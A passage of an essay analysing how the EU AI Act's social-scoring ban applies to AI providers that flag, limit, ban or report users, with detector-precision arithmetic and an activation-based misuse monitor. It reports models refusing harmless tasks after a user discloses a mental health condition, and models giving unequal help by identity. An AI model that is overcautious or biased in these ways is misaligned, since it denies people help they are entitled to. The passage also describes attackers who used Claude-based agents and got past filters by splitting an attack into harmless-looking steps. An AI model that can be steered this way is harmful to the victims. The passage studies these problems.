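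Paragraph 177 is also hard to apply to mistakes, because it compares a user's treatment with their misbehaviour, and a wrongly flagged user hasn't misbehaved. Taken literally, it would make any penalty for such a user disproportionate, yet every safety system makes some errors. An authority would more plausibly judge the system as a whole, including how often it is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how quickly the provider corrects it.

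Other parts of the AI Act push providers to look for misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice for these companies lists help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons among those risks. Lawmakers are unlikely to have meant to require this work while forbidding every way of identifying dangerous users. But a provider can do much of this work by controlling what the model will answer, so the duty doesn't justify every kind of record about users.

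### Six designs

The table applies the ban to six things a provider or user might do. The last column shows how likely a court is to agree, not whether the design is wise.

| Design | Does the ban cover it? | How sure is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request because of its content | No | Very sure |
| Limiting an account after repeated flagged requests | No, if the limits are proportionate | Fairly sure |
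| Giving less help because of inferred nationality, religion or mental health | Yes, if the provider does it deliberately and over time | Fairly sure; much less so for accidental bias |
| Sharing a trust score | Yes with employers or insurers; perhaps not with other AI companies | Very sure about the former, unsure about the latter |
| A ban that also removes email, documents or paid work tools | Sometimes | Unsure |
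| A landlord or agency using an assistant to rank applicants | Yes, if the ranking uses unrelated data or leads to disproportionate treatment | Fairly sure for the landlord, less so for the provider |

Refusing a single request is the easiest case, because the assistant is judging one message and not a person's conduct over time.

The ban probably doesn't apply either if the assistant forms a view of the person during the conversation. *TrustMI* (2026) studied how far models rely on claims that a user cannot prove, which might include a claim to be a nurse. It used 2,000 contrasting conversations about ability, benevolence and integrity to find adjustments to a model's internal activity that made six models more or less willing to rely on such claims. The adjustments also changed how the models handled harmful requests. A model can therefore contain something like a trust estimate that no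 database stores. An estimate that disappears when the conversation ends is hardly a social score, but it would be much closer to one if the provider saved it and applied it the following month.

Limiting an account after repeated flags meets more of the ban's conditions, since the provider evaluates conduct over time and treats the user worse because of it. The limit is probably still lawful because the conduct took place on the service the provider is protecting, but it has to be proportionate. Someone who has asked several times for working malware can reasonably lose help with hacking, while permanently blocking a user over two tasteless jokes would be hard to defend. The provider is safest if it restricts only the kind of help the user has misused.

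### Less help for certain kinds of people

The ban expressly covers traits that a system infers. A user's nationality or religion is no evidence that a request is dangerous, so a provider that stored a guess about either and gave the user less help because of it would be penalising someone who had done nothing wrong. The Commission notes that EU discrimination law also applies to scores based on grounds such as religion or ethnic origin. Data protection law gives extra protection to information about religion and health.

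Mental health is more complicated. If a user has said they are thinking of suicide, an assistant that becomes careful about medicine doses is using relevant information to protect them. It would not have that justification for giving the same user less help with a tax return, or for treating them as more likely to be a criminal. Some models have shown signs of this broader caution. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on harmful and harmless tasks, with and without a short user biography, which in one version disclosed a mental health condition. Adding the biography and the disclosure tended to make models refuse more of the harmful tasks, but several models also refused more of the harmless ones.

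The ban on social scoring probably doesn't cover unplanned bias, because it applies to systems that someone intends or uses for evaluating people, and the effects of this bias may last for only one conversation. The effects may also follow no sensible policy. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, with requests for one-sentence answers on race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but hardly ever refused when the request used features of African American dialect. Haq and Saldías think the models were reacting to explicit identity words. Whatever the cause, the ban would be of little use to a user who got less help after mentioning his race.

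### Scores that leave the company

Someone could lose a job offer because questions they asked about poisons while writing a novel lowered a shared trust score. An employer or insurer using that score would be using a chatbot's safety data in an unrelated context, which the ban's first test forbids. The AI company could be responsible for supplying the score, and the employer for using it. Warning an employer that an employee has used a work account to write malware is different, because the employer pays for the account and has a good reason to know.

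Sharing information about users with other AI companies is harder to judge. A person whom one company bans for seeking help with a biological weapon can open an account with a competitor the same day. Warning the competitor would serve the same purpose as the ban, much as shops share warnings about stolen cards. But the companies have different rules, and one company's mistake would affect the user at all of them. A report of a specific, verified act is easier to defend than a trustworthiness score, because the second company can assess the evidence and the user can respond to it.

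Reporting someone to the police raises a separate issue, the AI Act's ban on predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality. According to the Commission, the ban generally doesn't cover companies that assess risks in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests, if any link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A provider that searches for people planning a shooting is deliberately looking for crime, so it may not qualify for that exception. The ban can also apply to a company that assesses people on behalf of the police, or because a law requires it to assess the risk of particular offences. New duties to look for attackers could therefore make the ban more likely to apply to AI companies.

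Reporting what a user wrote is fairly safe. If a user has described a plan to attack a named school, a trained person can check the conversation, and the report doesn't depend on a profile alone. Reporting someone only because they resemble past attackers would be much harder to justify.

### Losing more than the assistant

Google offers its assistant, email and document storage through the same account. If a company closed an entire account like this over a flagged chat, the user could lose years of correspondence and the files they need for work. What someone asked a chatbot usually has no bearing on whether they should be able to read their email, even if one company runs both. The closure might therefore fail the tests for both unrelated contexts and proportionality.

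A court would probably accept the wider closure if the user had also sent threats by email or stored child abuse images among their documents, but would be less likely to accept it for a few attempts to trick the chatbot into writing pornography. This is uncertain mainly because no court has decided whether two products from one company share a context. Consumer law may also matter when people have paid for the tools, since the Commission notes that social scoring by a business can be an unfair commercial practice. The provider could avoid much of the risk by closing only the assistant, or by giving the user time to download their files.

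### When the user is the scorer

A landlord who pastes rental applications into an assistant and asks for a ranking becomes the deployer of an AI system. The AI Act exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit as professional, so a landlord with even one flat probably can't use the exemption. Ranking applicants by income and past rent payments would usually be lawful, but using years of their social media posts, or guesses about their religion, could easily break the ban on social scoring. An agency that ranks job applicants is subject to the same ban, and must also follow the rules for high-risk systems once those rules take effect.

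The assistant's provider also has some responsibility. The Commission expects it to forbid banned uses in its terms, build in safeguards where it can, and act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system, but its checks should not amount to general monitoring of customers' activities. For example, the provider could reasonably train the assistant to refuse an open request to rank tenants by religion, but it isn't expected to read every landlord's chats looking for such requests.

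### When most flags are wrong

Even if the design is lawful, the accuracy of an estimate limits what a provider can fairly do with it. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people, is planning serious misuse. A detector catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then check every flag, confirming 90 percent of the correct ones and mistakenly confirming 1 percent of the wrong ones.

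| Stage | Planning misuse | Not planning misuse | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | About 100,000 | About 0.9% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 810 | About 1,000 | About 45% |

Before the review, more than 99 in 100 flagged users are innocent. A flag is still enough reason to have a trained person read the conversation or to have the assistant ask what the user is working on, and it may be enough to withhold one dangerous piece of information. It isn't enough to close accounts automatically, because the provider would shut out about 111 innocent people for every dangerous one.

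Slightly more than half of the users still flagged after the review are innocent. At this level of certainty, a temporary limit on the dangerous kind of help is reasonable, especially if the user can get it lifted within a few days. A permanent ban on everyone the review confirmed would still affect about 1,000 innocent people, so the provider should require more before banning anyone, such as a request with no plausible innocent explanation or a chance for the user to reply. A report to the police also needs strong evidence about the particular person.

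One objection is that these standards are too high when lives are at stake. If each correct flag prevented a massacre, acting on the unreviewed list might do more good than harm, even if it sent police to 100,000 innocent homes. The arithmetic is right, but the same reasoning would justify almost any intrusion if the feared disaster were big enough. It also assumes that a drastic response would prevent the attack and that nothing milder would. Reading the flagged conversations first does little harm by comparison, though reviewers in this example would miss 90 of the 900 dangerous users the detector had found.

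The improvement in precision depends heavily on how well reviewers reject false alarms. If they wrongly confirmed 10 percent of the innocent users instead of 1 percent, precision would be only about 7.5 percent. Reviewers who fear missing the next attack may confirm too many cases, while those who see hundreds of false alarms may become careless. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the detector, because a realistic threat in a thriller looks much like a real one.

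Reviewing all 100,900 flags would be affordable. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 16,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly ten people. The bigger problem is that strangers would read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

### What a real detector can do

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it works. They tested it on pieces of transcripts from AI agents, some of which involved harmful requests or assistance. When set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless transcripts in a calibration set, the classifier caught 93.1 percent of the harmful pieces, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7 percent. The classifier reduced the system's output speed by only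 0.6 percent in one test with 64 simultaneous users, so it is practical to run all the time.

That detection rate is slightly better than the invented one, but the allowance for false alarms is fifty times higher. The test also measured pieces of work rather than people, so false alarms would add up if a provider kept a record of each user. If each harmless piece of work had a separate 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, an innocent user would have a 99 percent chance of at least one flag after 100 pieces. Real errors would cluster around certain users and subjects, but heavy users would still collect more false flags than light ones. The classifier is therefore well suited to pausing a reply for a closer look, but not to marking a person as suspicious after one alarm.

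A provider can improve precision by searching a smaller group. If it looked only at users asking for advanced help with dangerous pathogens, and 1 in 1,000 of them was planning misuse, the detector in the invented example would have a precision of about 47 percent before any review. The real figure would probably be lower, because legitimate virologists are harder to tell apart from bioterrorists than average users are. If the false positive rate in this group were 1 percent, precision would fall to about 8 percent. That would still be about nine times the precision of searching everyone, and the provider would examine far fewer people's conversations.

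### Can a lawful estimate still wrong users?

People may stop asking important questions if they think an assistant is judging them. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), researchers interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most were comfortable discussing the subject in general but less comfortable with topics such as abortion. Some feared that a chatbot could flag what they wrote or that the authorities could demand it from the company, and worries about abortion questions were more common in states that restrict abortion. Some participants left out personal details or kept separate accounts for work and private life. The separate accounts suggest that some users already see work and private life as different contexts, whether or not a provider's system does.

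Other evidence suggests that many people aren't deterred. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) found in interviews that almost all participants shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One participant had talked to a chatbot about grieving for their father. Interviews can't show how many questions people decide not to ask, and neither study tested the effect of a trust estimate. But users' openness is a weak defence of secret scoring, since people who confide in an assistant may not know that what they say could affect how far the provider trusts them.

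A second possible wrong is unequal help, which users may never notice. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of identity in a user's writing changed models' answers about medicine, law, government benefits and pay. Models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants. The models were answering questions, not assessing whether users were dangerous, but a system that estimates trust from the same text could pick up the same signals.

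An unnecessary refusal can also do more than withhold information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for mental health support. Their experience of a refusal depended on what they had expected, how the chatbot worded it, where it sent them for help and what happened next. A vague refusal that would mildly annoy a programmer could therefore matter much more to someone who had finally decided to ask for help.

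Secrecy makes both problems worse, since users can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. In the reproductive health interviews, 15 of the 18 participants believed the company would probably keep copies of data they had deleted. A provider that deletes old flags gains little trust by doing so unless users know about it.

The victims of misuse have a strong opposing claim. They never agreed to an AI company's terms and, unlike a dissatisfied user, can't protect themselves by choosing another assistant. The families in Tumbler Ridge are the clearest example. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers, probably backed by the Chinese state, used agents built on Claude. They point out that filters and refusals work much less well when an attacker combines many harmless-looking steps, which is another reason to keep some record of what a user has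 already done.

Defenders of trust estimates can also argue that the estimates make assistants more useful. Without them, a provider has to set the same rules for everyone, strict enough for its most dangerous user. Nurses would get less help with overdoses, and security researchers would get less help with software flaws. The provider could instead demand identity documents from everyone, but that would be much more intrusive for most people than an automated check. Critics reply that monitoring 100 million people to find 1,000 dangerous users also treats everyone as a suspect, though less openly than demanding documents does.

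The critics are right about monitoring, but the burden on most people is small if software checks a message, finds nothing and keeps no record. An honest mistake isn't necessarily a serious wrong either, if the user loses a few minutes and someone corrects it. The objection is much stronger when people lose help because of who they are, or when a lasting record counts against them and they can't respond to it. The AI Act's ban doesn't cover all such cases, so avoiding them depends partly on other laws and partly on the provider.

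### Conditions for a fair estimate

These problems suggest five conditions. EU law already requires part of each, though the details depend on the service and on how serious the consequences are.

| Condition | What EU law already requires | What providers could add |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Collect data for a specific purpose and don't reuse it for an incompatible one | Assess each danger separately and never calculate a general trust score |
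| Expiry | Don't keep personal data longer than the purpose needs | Publish fixed periods, and delete flags soon after a reviewer dismisses them |
| No sharing | Don't use a score to treat people worse in unrelated contexts | Share no scores at all, only verified incidents where there is a serious danger |
| Graded responses | Don't treat people in a way that is disproportionate to their conduct | Warn first where it is safe, limit only the misused kind of help, and ban last |
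| Reasons and appeal | Offer an explanation and human review for fully automated decisions with serious effects | Do the same for every lasting limit, with an appeal to someone outside the company |

"Safety" is too broad a purpose, because it can cover anything from biological weapons to rude language. According to FPF, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's fraud register had no legal basis and that its purpose was not defined well enough. An AI company could avoid such a poorly defined purpose by keeping its record of cyber misuse separate from its record of violent threats, with different staff and different consequences for each.

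Expiry matters because false flags accumulate. If an innocent user has a 0.1 percent chance of being falsely flagged each month, the chance of at least one false flag over ten years is about 11 percent. A provider that never deletes flags will eventually hold false ones on many innocent users. A provider could justify keeping evidence of a serious confirmed threat much longer, since a dangerous person may wait months before acting, but that reason doesn't apply to flags a reviewer has rejected.

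A provider can tell most users which rule they broke and in which conversation, without revealing the exact wording or threshold that triggers a detector. It may need to delay the explanation if the police are investigating. Even when responses are graded, someone who asks for help with an attack planned for that night shouldn't get a warning and another try.

It is unclear how far the Digital Services Act's rules on reasons and complaints protect people who lose access to an assistant. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, not as an online platform (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Officials called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to prompts, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital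 safety rules*, 2026). But Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) notes that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, and that it is uncertain whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately. Someone banned over an ordinary chat may therefore have to rely on data protection law.

By January 2027, OpenAI must also start assessing and reducing the systemic risks from ChatGPT, including risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that this assessment could cover the chat function as a "related system". Approved researchers will be able to request data on such risks. If the data include enforcement records, the researchers could begin to count how many users lose access by mistake and check whether some groups lose it more often.
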